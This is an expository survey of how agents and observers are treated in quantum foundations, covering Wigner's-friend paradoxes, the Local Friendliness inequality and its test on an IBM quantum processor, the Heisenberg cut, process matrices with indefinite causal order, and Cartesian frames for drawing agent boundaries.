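The case of Bohmian mechanics, also called de Broglie–Bohm theory, is disputed. Frauchiger and Renner (2016), in *Single-world interpretations of quantum theory cannot be self-consistent*, argued that this theory has single outcomes and agrees with quantum theory on all scales, and so must give contradictory answers when different experimenters apply it. Lazarovici and Hubert, in *How Quantum Mechanics Can Consistently Describe the Use of Itself* (2019), replied that no inconsistency arises once one considers the complete physical situation. In Bohmian mechanics, Ursula's measurement of one laboratory can affect results in the other at a distance. Alice therefore can't predict Wigner's result from her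 coin alone if Ursula measures her first.

Lazarovici and Hubert also find that Q tacitly assumes an outside observer may ignore any collapse inside the laboratory. Ursula's inference needs the full superposition of heads and tails. But Alice, who has seen tails, discards the heads term and uses only the state she prepared for Bob. The argument then combines conclusions from both descriptions.

The 2018 version of the paper makes a weaker claim than the 2016 version. According to *Wigner and his many friends* (2019), the first version concluded that no single-world interpretation can be logically consistent, while the second concludes only that there is no straightforward way to extend quantum theory to complex systems. The weaker claim seems right, since Lazarovici and Hubert's reply describes a single-world theory that would avoid the contradiction by restricting what agents may infer.

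### Can a restriction on reasoning avoid the contradiction?

Scott Aaronson summed up a common objection to the argument as "It's hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain". A measurement like Ursula's scrambles Alice's memory, so nobody should trust what Alice concludes afterwards. Del Rio and Renner agree, but say this doesn't affect the argument, because Alice makes her prediction before Ursula measures her and Bob makes his before Wigner measures him.

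Alexios Polychronakos proposes the stronger restriction that agents should not rely on a prediction if someone will scramble the predictor's memory at *any* time, even later. This removes the contradiction. To test the proposal, del Rio and Renner describe a simpler experiment. Alice and Bob share a pair of qubits in the state $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)$. Bob measures his qubit, gets 1, and tells Alice he is certain that she will get 1 too. She measures hers and gets 1. Much later, Wigner scrambles Bob's memory.

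Under Polychronakos's restriction, Alice should not have relied on Bob's prediction. But she checked it before Wigner did anything. If Wigner's later measurement of Bob made such predictions unreliable, they would sometimes fail in the runs where Wigner was going to measure him. Wigner could then send messages into the past by choosing whether to measure Bob, which quantum theory doesn't allow.

Del Rio and Renner have two other objections. First, they argue that the restriction is vague, since a measurement at a slightly different angle from Ursula's also leads to a contradiction. If every later measurement counted, we could not trust any reasoning, because all our memories eventually interact with their surroundings. Second, they argue that people need rule C. In quantum cryptography, for example, Alice has to infer "Bob used the X basis" from "Bob announced that he used the X basis". She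 could do without the rule by simulating Bob as a quantum system, but the memory needed to do this for a network of $N$ agents grows exponentially with $N$.

The objection about messages into the past depends on Bob having told Alice his prediction. In the four-person experiment, neither Alice nor Bob says anything to anyone outside. If Alice did announce her prediction, a copy of her coin result would exist outside the laboratory, and outsiders would have to describe the coin as a mixture of heads and tails. Ursula would then get "ok" half the time whether the coin landed heads or tails, and Bob would have seen 0 in two-thirds of those "ok" rounds, so the first step of the argument would fail.

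This suggests a narrower rule, that nobody should rely on a certainty recorded only inside a laboratory that someone else will measure as a whole. It would block the contradiction without affecting ordinary conversations. It would also avoid the objection about messages, since nobody outside could check such a prediction without opening the laboratory. But del Rio and Renner also require that a rule be usable by an agent who is a physical system with partial information about the world. Bob may be unable to use this one, because he may not know what Ursula plans to do to Alice. The narrower rule is also no more precise than Polychronakos's about which measurements count.

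### Box world and the toy theory

Does the contradiction come from something peculiar to quantum theory? *Multi-agent paradoxes beyond quantum theory* looked for it in *box world*, an imaginary theory that describes systems only by their inputs and outputs. Box world allows stronger correlations than quantum theory does, though nobody can use them to send a signal. Its best-known device is the *PR box*, named after Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich. Alice enters a bit $X$ and gets a random bit $a$, Bob enters $Y$ and gets $b$, and the results always satisfy

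$$a\oplus b=XY.$$

So they get the same result unless both enter 1.

Alice and Bob both enter 0 and store their results. Ursula and Wigner then treat the two laboratories as if they were the unused halves of the PR box, and both enter 1. Their results are $u$ and $w$, which are now bits. Suppose Wigner gets $w=0$. He and Ursula both entered 1, so their results must differ and $u=1$. Ursula entered 1 and Bob entered 0, so their results must agree and $b=1$. Bob and Alice both entered 0, so $a=1$. Alice entered 0 and Wigner entered 1, so $w=1$, which contradicts Wigner's result of 0.

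If he had got 1, the same steps would have led to 0. The contradiction therefore arises in every run, for every agent and every result, not just in one round out of 12. It resembles a liar paradox in which four people stand in a circle, the first three each say that the next person is telling the truth, and the fourth says that the first is lying.

This result depends on how agents in box world store their measurement outcomes, which the theory doesn't determine. The paper requires only that an outsider can still do to the laboratory whatever she could have done to the system before the measurement, and gives a simple example that meets this requirement. In this artificial example, Alice's memory becomes "superglued" to the system she measured, so that Ursula can only measure the two together. If Ursula could separate them, she could use them to send a signal that the theory forbids. She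 also can't find out which measurement Alice made, or whether Alice made one.

The example is still informative because box world has no counterpart of the CNOT gate and the agents' memories don't evolve reversibly. In the thesis that includes this work, *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories*, Venkatesh (2021) concludes that such paradoxes don't require reversible memories. They may instead require some form of *contextuality*. Roughly, a theory is contextual if we can't assume that every measurement reveals a value that already existed and doesn't depend on what else is measured.

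The toy theory supports this idea. It reproduces much of quantum theory but isn't contextual, and the Wigner's friend scenario causes no difficulty in it. Alice knows one fact about the hidden state of the qubit and her memory, Wigner knows another fact about how the two are correlated, and both can be right.

Hausmann and colleagues also tried to reproduce the four-person experiment. The original version is impossible in the toy theory, because Alice would have to prepare $\{1,2\}$ or $\{1,3\}$ depending on her coin, which toy agents can't do. Hausmann and colleagues therefore put all the correlations into the starting state, and proved that no choice of starting state and measurements leads to a contradiction. Intuitively, this is because the hidden states already determine all four results, and if each inference is true of those results, a chain of them can't lead to a false conclusion.

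Hausmann and colleagues conjecture that every paradox of this kind proves that the theory in which it arises is contextual, and that every contextual theory allows such a paradox. Quantum theory, box world and the toy theory all fit the conjecture, but these three examples don't prove it.

### Local Friendliness

The argument so far concerns what agents may infer. A related theorem restricts the statistics an experiment can produce, so experimenters can in principle test it. Bong and colleagues published it in 2020 under the name *Local Friendliness*, and Laux and Cavalcanti state it with two assumptions. *Absoluteness of Observed Events* means that whatever an observer sees is a single fact for everyone, not relative to her or to a branch of the quantum state. *Local Agency* means that an intervention is correlated with relevant events only in its future light cone, the region of spacetime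 that light from it can reach.

The simplest version involves three people. A source sends one qubit of an entangled pair to Bob and the other to Charlie, who works in a sealed laboratory inside Alice's. Charlie measures his qubit and sees $c$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Alice then chooses between two settings. With the first, she asks Charlie what he saw and takes his answer as her outcome, $A_1=c$. With the second, she reverses everything that happened in his laboratory, including his memory of the result, and then measures the qubit herself to get $A_2$. Bob has two ordinary settings, with outcomes $B_1$ and $B_2$.

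Absoluteness implies that Charlie saw a definite $c$ even in the runs where Alice erased it. Local Agency implies that how often he sees each value doesn't depend on the settings. It also implies that, among runs with the same $c$, neither Alice's nor Bob's results depend on the other's setting.

Take the runs in which Charlie saw a particular $c$, and put a bar over a letter for the average outcome in those runs. When Alice asks Charlie, the average of $A_1B_1$ is $c\bar B_1$ and that of $A_1B_2$ is $c\bar B_2$. For the other setting we can use the fact that any two numbers that are each $+1$ or $-1$ have the product $|A+B|-1$. The average of $A_2B_1$ is therefore at least $|\bar A_2+\bar B_1|-1$, and similarly for $B_2$. Putting these together,

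$$-\langle A_1B_1\rangle+\langle A_1B_2\rangle-\langle A_2B_1\rangle-\langle A_2B_2\rangle\;\le\;|\bar B_2-\bar B_1|+2-|\bar A_2+\bar B_1|-|\bar A_2+\bar B_2|\;\le\;2.$$

The last step holds because $|\bar A_2+\bar B_1|+|\bar A_2+\bar B_2|\ge|\bar B_2-\bar B_1|$. The bound is the same for both values of $c$, so it holds for all the runs together. Laux and Cavalcanti subtract 2 from the left-hand side and call the result $S_{\text{LF}}$, so the bound becomes $S_{\text{LF}}\le0$.

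Apart from the signs and the shift by 2, this is the CHSH inequality. But the derivation only requires Charlie's result to exist in every run, which it does because he saw it. It doesn't assume that the qubits carry instructions for every setting, and Bob's outcomes, and the one that Alice gets after erasing Charlie's memory, can be random to any degree.

Quantum theory violates the bound. If Charlie is a system that Alice can reverse perfectly, each of the four terms contributes $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}$, and

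$$S_{\text{LF}}=2\sqrt2-2\approx0.828.$$

Anyone who accepts this prediction for a real observer must give up one of the two assumptions. Everett's followers and QBists give up Absoluteness. Bohmians and superdeterminists keep Absoluteness but give up Local Agency, because they allow correlations between a setting and events outside its future light cone. Defenders of objective collapse can keep both assumptions, because they expect the violation to disappear once Charlie is large enough.

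### Who can play Charlie?

The theorem applies only if Charlie observes something. The first experiments used a property of a photon in his place, and they violated the inequality. If a system observes another whenever it gains information about it, these experiments refuted Local Friendliness, apart from the usual loopholes. Relational quantum mechanics, which takes facts to be relative to physical systems, defines observation this broadly. Anyone who wants to keep both assumptions can answer that a photon doesn't observe anything.

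Most people would accept a human Charlie as an observer. But Alice would have to reverse everything that happened to him, including his collisions with air molecules, which is far beyond any known technology. In 2023, Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel proposed replacing him with a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. A program on an ideal quantum computer is a sequence of reversible gates, so Alice could undo the program's thoughts by running the gates backwards. They modified the assumptions of the theorem to suit such an observer and called the result "Thoughtful" Local Friendliness.

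Their experiment needs a much better quantum computer than any that exists. It also needs people to agree that the program observes something. Someone who thinks only living things observe could still keep both assumptions, but it would be harder to deny that the program is an observer than to deny that a photon is, because the program can describe what it saw and discuss what that implies.

Until such a computer exists, experimenters can make Charlie gradually more elaborate. William Zeng and colleagues do this by increasing his "branch factor", one measure of how closely he resembles an observer. Laux and Cavalcanti do it by making him act on what he has recorded.

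### Four Charlies on a quantum processor

Laux and Cavalcanti ran the experiment on ibm_marrakesh, an IBM quantum processor, with each of their agents as Charlie. They used the Guessing Agent, the Betting Agent, the control that always stakes ¾, and a simple Reflex Agent, which switches another qubit on or leaves it off depending on its record.

When Alice asks Charlie, the processor reads the memory qubit that holds his first record. When she reverses him, the processor has to undo everything he did, including placing the bet and collecting the payout, before it measures the original qubit. A run with the Betting Agent takes five two-qubit gates if Alice asks and nine if she reverses him. A run with the Reflex Agent takes three and five, respectively.

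For each agent, Laux and Cavalcanti did 10 runs of 10,000 repetitions on the processor. They also simulated the circuits, without noise and with a model of the processor's noise. The bound is 0 in every case.

| Charlie | Ideal simulation | Simulation with noise | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex Agent | 0.826 | 0.679 | 0.465 ± 0.009 |
| Guessing Agent | 0.828 | 0.666 | 0.435 ± 0.013 |
| Always-¾ Agent | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.378 ± 0.019 |
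| Betting Agent | 0.831 | 0.663 | 0.306 ± 0.012 |

All four values on the processor are well above 0. The ideal simulations agree with the theoretical 0.828, apart from statistical fluctuations, so according to quantum theory it makes no difference whether Charlie bets or merely records.

On the processor, the violation shrinks as Charlie gets more elaborate. Ordinary noise is much more likely to explain this than new physics, since more elaborate agents need more gates, though one might expect a similar trend if new physics came into play with observers, as Wigner thought. The noise model doesn't reproduce the drop, but it leaves out known problems such as interference between neighbouring qubits. Laux and Cavalcanti say the data can't be used to separate the effect of Charlie's complexity from the effect of the circuit's complexity.

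The control agent uses the same number of two-qubit gates as the Guessing Agent, but its value is 0.057 lower. This is nearly as large as the difference of 0.072 between the control and the Betting Agent. If using a record weakened the violation, we would expect the Guessing Agent to have the lower value, because it consults its memory and the control doesn't. The control and Guessing Agent circuits ran on partly different physical qubits, which may be enough to explain the difference between them.

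Alice may also misread Charlie's record. If the probability of this is $\varepsilon$, the bound rises from 0 to $4\varepsilon$, because each of the two averages that use his record can shift by $2\varepsilon$. Laux and Cavalcanti estimated $\varepsilon$ at between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent for the four agents, which raises the bound to between 0.07 and 0.09. Even the Betting Agent's value of 0.306 is far above that range.

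However, Laux and Cavalcanti obtained these estimates from modified circuits. They set Charlie's memory to a known value instead of letting him record one, and left out the steps in which Alice undoes the recording. The estimates therefore don't include errors from the recording gate, and applying them to the real experiment requires an extra assumption. Laux and Cavalcanti call the procedure a practical diagnostic and don't claim that it gives an upper limit on the error.

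They don't claim that their agents are observers in the sense of the 2023 proposal either. They call the Betting Agent a rudimentary "quantum user of quantum mechanics", which overstates what it does, since it is a circuit that only carries out a ready-made rule. None of the agents could take part in Frauchiger and Renner's argument, which requires agents who can work out what somebody else is certain of.

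### Where Alice's and Bob's settings come from

In the experiment, Charlie is a physical system with a memory and a fixed policy. He consists only of qubits and gates, so Alice can run him backwards. The theorem, however, treats Alice and Bob as external agents. They appear in the inequality only as settings and outcomes, and Local Agency requires their settings to be interventions.

On the processor, those settings come from qubits too. In each run, after Charlie has finished, the processor measures the two choice qubits and uses the results to select the operations it carries out for Alice and Bob. So one qubit on the chip stands for an observer's memory and another for a free choice. The main difference is that the processor reads a choice qubit at once and stores the result as an ordinary bit, but doesn't read Charlie's memory until Alice has either asked him for his result or reversed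 his measurement.

If the processor left the choice qubits unread as well, Alice would be in a superposition of asking Charlie and reversing him. To compute the averages in the inequality, an outsider must assign each run to one setting or the other, and this would no longer be possible during the run. The outsider could still sort the runs after reading everything at the end, but to apply the theorem would have to assume that the settings had definite values all along. This is similar to Absoluteness, the assumption that Charlie's result had a definite value all along.

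Early readout doesn't make the settings independent of the rest of the experiment. Although the choice qubits are far from the others on the chip and share no two-qubit gates with them, they belong to the same device, and something in it could influence both the settings and the outcomes. The independence of the settings is therefore uncertified, but Local Agency requires it, just as the CHSH derivation requires measurement independence. Alice and Bob should also be too far apart for a signal to pass between them during a run. For the longest circuit, they would need to be about 1.8 kilometres apart, but they are on the same chip.

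Laux and Cavalcanti suggest using separate devices linked by an entangled pair, with random settings supplied from outside. Alice would need a quantum computer that can receive a qubit, but Bob would need only a simple detector. Outside settings would make a common cause less likely, though their source would also be a physical system. The experimenters would describe Charlie gate by gate but leave the source's workings out of the model, and so would treat its output as an intervention.

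## Where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins

On Laux and Cavalcanti's chip, one qubit counted as Charlie's memory and another as the source of Alice's choice because the experimenters gave them those roles. Any description of an agent involves a decision like this. The external treatment requires deciding which equipment belongs to the experimenter and which to what she is studying, while the physical treatment requires deciding which of the world's variables are hers.

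### The movable cut

In textbook quantum theory, the boundary between the agent and the world is the Heisenberg cut. Everything on the world's side evolves unitarily, and the observer on the other side uses the Born rule to calculate the probabilities of measurement outcomes. John von Neumann showed in his 1932 textbook that a physicist can move the cut without changing these probabilities.

Let Alice's photon be in the state $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$. If the cut lies between the photon and the detector, the Born rule gives outcome 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$. If the detector and her notebook are also on the far side, two CNOT gates pass the value along, and the state becomes

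$$\alpha|000\rangle+\beta|111\rangle.$$

Applying the Born rule to the notebook gives $|\alpha|^2$ again. We can also add her retina, her optic nerve and part of her brain. Each new link adds a digit to both terms without changing the amplitudes.

This result lets a physicist put the cut anywhere along the chain, but a cut is still needed because somebody has to apply the Born rule at the end. The result also covers only questions about the recorded value. A test on the photon, detector and notebook as a whole, like Wigner's on the sealed laboratory, could still show whether the state had collapsed at the detector. Decoherence makes such tests hopeless for ordinary notebooks, so in practice the position of the cut doesn't affect the statistics. We therefore can't use the statistics to determine which links in the chain are parts of Alice.

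### Are the instruments part of the agent?

Niels Bohr placed classically describable instruments between the quantum system and the observer. QBists, who hold that the outcome of a measurement is an agent's experience, count the instruments as part of the agent. In *Extending the Agent in QBism*, Pienaar (2020) asks how this can be right when instruments need calibration, their users need training, and some instruments are better than others.

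He gives the example of a car going over a bump. The driver feels a bump in the road, while a passenger feels a jolt in the seat. The car works as an extension of the driver's body, but the passenger's body ends at the skin. In QBist terms, they are two agents with different experiences, and a passenger who takes the wheel can change from one agent into the other.

Pienaar divides the change into two steps, the first of which is *tuning*. Alice prepares an instrument in some fixed state, lets it interact with the photon, and measures the instrument. The instrument is tuned if its results have the same probabilities as those of a direct measurement on the photon, whatever state the photon was in. For example, a blank qubit that interacts with the photon through a CNOT gate is tuned for the Z measurement. If Alice applies a Hadamard gate to the photon first, the qubit is tuned for the X measurement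 instead.

The second step is *extension*. Alice stops regarding the instrument as a separate system and postulates that using it simply is measuring the photon. Pienaar compares this to getting used to new spectacles, when the wearer stops seeing images in the lenses and starts seeing through them. Extension moves the cut and changes the list of measurements Alice can make. She gains direct measurements on the photon and gives up all measurements on the instrument, including those that could have revealed its entanglement with the photon and so shown where the cut was. She can reverse the step, for instance when the instrument breaks and she has to examine it as an object.

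Quantum theory doesn't specify when Alice should extend herself. Pienaar calls this choice a free postulate, because no set of bets could exploit her whichever way she chooses. An agent has to draw the boundary before she can use the theory. But he grants that some choices are easier than others. A person can quickly learn to feel the ground through a cane, but would find this difficult or impossible with a chair or a piece of string. He leaves the explanation to a future account of tuning.

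He does explain what makes one instrument better than another without assuming that measurements reveal true values. An instrument is at least as good as a second one if Alice could imitate the second by processing the results of the first. A perfect detector is better than one that is wrong one time in ten, because she could imitate the bad one by altering a tenth of the perfect one's results at random. A theorem of David Blackwell's implies that an instrument that is better in this sense is at least as useful for every goal. But Alice can't use an upright polaroid to imitate a tilted one, or the reverse, so which one she should prefer depends on what she wants to know. Classical physics would allow a single instrument that is best for all purposes, whereas quantum theory allows many that nobody can improve on. An agent's goals can therefore affect which instruments become part of her.

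In *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, Evans gives the agent less freedom, arguing that the physical constitution of a class of embodied agents determines how they divide the world into system, apparatus and environment. The division matters because decoherence presupposes it. For example, the state $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)$ of a photon and a memory is also $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|{+}{+}\rangle+|{-}{-}\rangle)$, so the correlation alone doesn't make the memory a record of Z rather than of X. An environment that keeps copying the Z value would settle this, but somebody has to say what counts as the environment. Evans's account explains why people agree about measurement results, since they have similar bodies and interact with things in similar ways. But it doesn't explain how to distinguish the body from its surroundings, which has to be done before the body's constitution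 can determine anything.

### Subsystems from operations

Another approach defines an agent by what she can do. In *Agents, subsystems, and the conservation of information*, Chiribella (2018) starts with a single system, which could be the whole universe, and all the physical changes it can undergo. Any subset of these changes defines an agent, who can bring about the changes in that subset. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out gathering information and making decisions. He compares his agent to a test charge, which physicists imagine when they define an electric field and which is useful whether or not it exists.

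To find the part of the system that belongs to Alice, Chiribella introduces an adversary who can make any change that *commutes* with all of hers, meaning that the order in which his change and hers are made makes no difference. Two states of the whole system count as the same state of Alice's subsystem if the adversary can turn one into the other, if he can turn both into a common third state, or if a chain of such steps connects them.

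Suppose there are two qubits and Alice can perform any operation on the first. The adversary can then perform any operation on the second. By flipping it, he turns $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)$ into $\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|01\rangle+|10\rangle)$, so these two count as the same state for Alice. None of his operations connects $|00\rangle$ with $|10\rangle$, so those remain different. In general, two states are the same for her exactly when they have the same *partial trace* over the second qubit, which is the standard description of the first qubit by itself. Chiribella thus recovers the usual subsystem without mentioning places or measurements. The adversary can't send Alice a signal through this subsystem, because the construction has already discarded everything he can alter.

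A second example uses one photon and allows only reversible changes. Alice can only shift the phase between the two basic states, turning $\alpha|0\rangle+\beta|1\rangle$ into $\alpha|0\rangle+e^{i\theta}\beta|1\rangle$. Only phase shifts commute with all of her operations, so the adversary has the same powers as Alice. He can turn $|+\rangle$ into $|-\rangle$, so the two count as the same state. Only $|\alpha|^2$ and $|\beta|^2$ are left, and Alice's subsystem is a classical bit inside the photon. Her own operations are also phase shifts, so they have no effect on this bit. The construction can therefore assign an agent a subsystem that she cannot change.

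The construction determines the boundary from a list of operations, so a physicist has to stipulate only the list. However, the list still has to come from somebody who knows which operations Alice can perform. The boundary also encloses the things she acts on. Her brain and notebook are inside it only if they are part of the system she can change.

### Laboratories without a common clock

Independent agents in Chiribella's sense can act in either order with the same result. *Process matrices* describe agents who may influence each other without a fixed order of action. Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner (2011), in *Quantum correlations with no causal order*, put each agent in a closed laboratory. In each run, a system enters once, the agent operates on it, and it leaves once, with nothing else crossing the walls in between. Quantum theory holds as usual inside each laboratory, but the framework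 makes no assumption about how the laboratories are arranged in space or time.

Let the matrix $M_A$ represent one outcome of Alice's operation, including its effect on the system that passes through, and let $M_B$ do the same for Bob. The probability of the two outcomes is

$$p=\mathrm{Tr}\big[W(M_A\otimes M_B)\big].$$

The process matrix $W$ represents everything outside the laboratories, so the boundary between the agents and the world is part of the formula. If Alice and Bob send nothing out, $W$ is the joint state of the two systems they receive, and the formula is the Born rule. $W$ can also represent a channel from one laboratory to the other.

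The probabilities must never be negative, and they must add up to 1 whatever operations Alice and Bob choose. The second requirement serves the same purpose as the causality axiom in experiments with a fixed order. For example, it excludes a $W$ that carries Bob's output unchanged back to his own input.

Oreshkov and colleagues use a game to show that some permitted matrices don't fit any definite order. After the system enters her laboratory, Alice tosses a coin to get a bit $x$. Bob similarly gets $y$, and also a second bit $y'$. If $y'=0$, Alice has to guess $y$, and if $y'=1$, Bob has to guess $x$. Their guesses are $a$ and $b$, and their chance of success is

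$$p_{\text{succ}}=\tfrac12\big[P(a=y\,|\,y'=0)+P(b=x\,|\,y'=1)\big].$$

If Alice's laboratory comes first, she can send $x$ to Bob, so he can be right every time. But Bob hasn't tossed his coin yet when the system enters her laboratory, so she is right only half the time. The average is ¾, and it can't be higher if Bob comes first or if the order is random.

With the following process matrix they can do better:

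$$W=\tfrac14\Big[I+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\big(Z_{A_2}Z_{B_1}+Z_{A_1}X_{B_1}Z_{B_2}\big)\Big].$$

Subscript 1 marks a qubit that enters a laboratory, and subscript 2 marks a qubit that leaves it. $Z$ and $X$ are the matrices for the two measurements, with value $+1$ for result 0 and $-1$ for result 1. The first term correlates what Alice sends with Bob's $Z$ result. The second term correlates what Alice receives with Bob's $X$ result and what he sends.

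Alice always makes a Z measurement on the qubit she receives, uses the result as her guess, and sends out $|x\rangle$. When Bob has to guess $x$, he makes a Z measurement. The second term then averages to zero, and the first makes his result equal to $x$ with probability $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac1{\sqrt2})$. When Alice has to guess $y$, Bob makes an X measurement, which removes the first term. He sends out $|y\rangle$ if his result is 0 and the opposite state if it is 1, and Alice reads $y$ with the same probability. So

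$$p_{\text{succ}}=\frac{2+\sqrt2}{4}\approx0.854.$$

Bob's choice of measurement determines which way a noisy channel runs. *Bounding quantum correlations with indefinite causal order* (2014) shows that no process matrix does better within a restricted class of strategies that use two-valued measurements.

The limit of ¾ rests on the assumptions that the events have a definite causal structure, that the coins are free, and that the laboratories are closed. *The simplest causal inequalities and their violation* (2015) points out that tests of this kind don't depend on quantum theory, so they would apply to any later theory too. But they do require the laboratories to be closed, because Alice and Bob could also beat ¾ if a wire ran between their laboratories. Most physicists who saw such a result would probably look for a wire before giving up causal order.

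Nobody has had to choose so far because, according to *Experimental Aspects of Indefinite Causal Order in Quantum Mechanics* (2024), there is no known way to realise a process that violates a causal inequality. Experimenters have instead studied the *quantum switch*, in which a control qubit determines whether a system passes through Alice's laboratory before or after Bob's. If the control is in a superposition, so is the order. The switch then has no definite order, but it still can't violate a causal inequality.

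### Agents as groupings of data

Oreshkov and colleagues start with the laboratories and use $W$ to connect them. Grinbaum, who regards an agent as a named collection of inputs and outputs, starts with a global process that relates inputs to outputs, none of which yet belong to an agent. He then creates an agent, such as Alice, by grouping an input and an output under a name. The consistency conditions on the process determine which groupings are admissible, and there are often several.

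Grouping all the data into a single agent would leave no causal relations between agents to describe. At the other extreme is an agent with only an input or only an output, such as someone who prepares a system at the start of an experiment and does nothing else. Grinbaum calls such an agent "deficient". Its single data point can't support a law that connects inputs with outputs.

Two admissible agents may also be unable to describe each other as agents. If we describe the quantum switch in the order of Alice's own operations, she acts at one time, but Bob's single operation is in a superposition of coming before hers and coming after it. Grinbaum calls these two appearances Bob₁ and Bob₂ and says that neither is an independent agent. No reversible change of description that respects Alice's order combines them into one Bob who acts at one time. Bob therefore isn't an agent from Alice's perspective,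 though he is one from his own, in which Alice is spread out in time. Grinbaum calls two agents *friends* if each can give the other's operations a definite time, a criterion that Wigner and the friend in the sealed laboratory don't meet.

Changing the grouping can change what seems to cause what. In the *Lugano process*, each of three agents is in both the past and the future of the other two. Their results violate a causal inequality without contradiction. Representing the process as a circuit requires two more agents, one in the past of the original three and one in their future. The five-agent version no longer violates a causal inequality. Grinbaum concludes that agents are theoretical constructs used to organise the data into a lawful order.

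This brings agents into the theory. Hardy's man in the sealed room received cards that somebody had already filled in, each with a setting and a result. In Grinbaum's account, the theory rules out some ways of filling in the cards. But an agent of this kind isn't a physical system. It has no policy, it needs no energy, and nothing in the process explains why Alice's setting was 0. Grinbaum says that an agent has to keep its identity through an experiment, and he cites Everett's machines with their memories, but he adds that labelling the right parts of the data is enough from a purely operational point of view. Since the choices still enter as inputs, his proposal is a version of the external treatment in which the theory helps determine whose inputs they are.

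The consistency conditions are also a weak test of agency. Suppose Alice and Bob are in different cities and share an entangled pair, with no channel between them. We can regroup the data so that one "agent" receives Alice's photon and sends out Bob's, while the other does the reverse. This grouping also satisfies the conditions on $W$, because nothing that anybody sends out affects what anybody receives. The conditions therefore can't distinguish an agent split between two cities from Alice. The claim that Bob fails to be an agent for Alice means only that she can't assign a time to his operation. He can still do everything he could do before, and the claim is about agency only if agents have to act at definite times.

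### Two frames for the same worlds

In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues define an agent by its options, without using quantum theory. A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds (earlier, $W$ was a process matrix) consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a map that takes each pair $(a, e)$ to a world $a\cdot e$. One can write the frame as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

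Suppose Alice's source has a lamp that shows whether the next photon will be vertical or diagonal. A device reads the lamp and turns the polaroid. Alice has a switch with two positions. "Align" makes the device match the polaroid to the photon, and "cross" makes it choose the other position. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of polaroid and photon. If the agent is only the part of the device that turns the polaroid, the frame is

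| | Vertical photon | Diagonal photon |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
| Tilted | $w_3$ | $w_4$ |

If the agent is Alice together with the device and its lamp reader, the frame is

| | Vertical photon | Diagonal photon |
|---|---|---|
| Align | $w_1$ | $w_4$ |
| Cross | $w_3$ | $w_2$ |

The worlds are the same, but the two agents have different powers. An agent can *ensure* a set of worlds if one of its rows lies entirely inside the set, and can *prevent* it if one of its rows lies entirely outside. The second agent can ensure or prevent that the polaroid matches the photon, $\{w_1,w_4\}$. The first can do neither, but it can ensure that the polaroid is upright, $\{w_1,w_2\}$, which the second can't.

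A *morphism* from one frame to another shows that the second agent can stand in for the first. It consists of a function $g$ from the first agent's options to the second's, and a function $h$ from the second environment's options back to the first's, such that

$$a\cdot h(e)=g(a)\cdot e$$

for every $a$ and $e$. No morphism runs in either direction between these two frames. For example, "upright" would have to correspond to "align" when the photon is vertical and to "cross" when it is diagonal, but $g$ can only give one answer. Both frames do have a morphism to a larger one with four rows, whose agent can choose any rule for setting the polaroid by the lamp.

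*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a Cartesian frame as a dualistic way of dividing up a world in which the agent is still embedded. A frame separates agent from environment, as a dualist model does, but the same worlds can be divided in several ways, and the definition doesn't specify which is right. The rows of a frame are also options the agent could take, and the frame doesn't explain how the agent chooses one.

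### Is the boundary arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is a general feature of agency. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*, a broader notion than a Cartesian frame.

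In an example of Bohr's, a stick may or may not count as part of the person holding it. In Nan Jiang's work on learning programs, one can draw the boundary between agent and environment around the whole program, or put its random number generator and some of its processing in the environment. The program's best policy can depend on this choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables a causal model includes.

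The third condition, having a goal, is too easy to meet. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its aim, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if adaptation only requires the output to change, but not if it requires the rule itself to change.

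Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal definition of a reference frame or a proof. The last part seems the weakest, because "adaptive" has two meanings here, and once someone picks one, whether the thermostat adapts is a question of fact. The need to define an ambiguous word doesn't show much about agency. The argument about boundaries is harder to answer, because what the agent can do differs between the two frames for the switch and the polaroid, even if everyone agrees on the definitions.

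They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on them. The obvious objection is that some boundaries let us predict more than others. Suppose Alice sets her switch to "align" nine times in ten, whatever the lamp shows, and the source sends the two kinds of photon equally often. The polaroid is then upright half the time. Someone who treats the part that turns the polaroid as the agent could describe it as choosing at random. Now let the source send vertical photons 80 per cent of the time. The polaroid will be upright in

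$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\text{ per cent}$$

of the runs. The wider boundary predicts this, because Alice's habit hasn't changed. With the narrower one, the agent seems to have acquired a new preference for no reason.

Only the switch can serve as an intervention, because its position is independent of the photon, while the polaroid's position is not. The data don't always show which boundary is correct. If Alice used a fair coin to set the switch, the polaroid would be upright half the time whatever the source did, and the counts would fit both boundaries equally well. An experimenter would then have to cover the lamp and see what changed.

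Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames. They connect it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should regard a system as having beliefs and desires when this is the most useful way to understand it. They leave open which principles are defensible. Predictive power can't be the only one, because a complete physical description of the wires, the lamp and Alice's brain would predict at least as well as any description that mentions an agent. Treating Alice as an agent takes much less information, and how much accuracy to give up for that simplicity depends on what the description is for. So the boundary isn't arbitrary, but there may not be a single best one.

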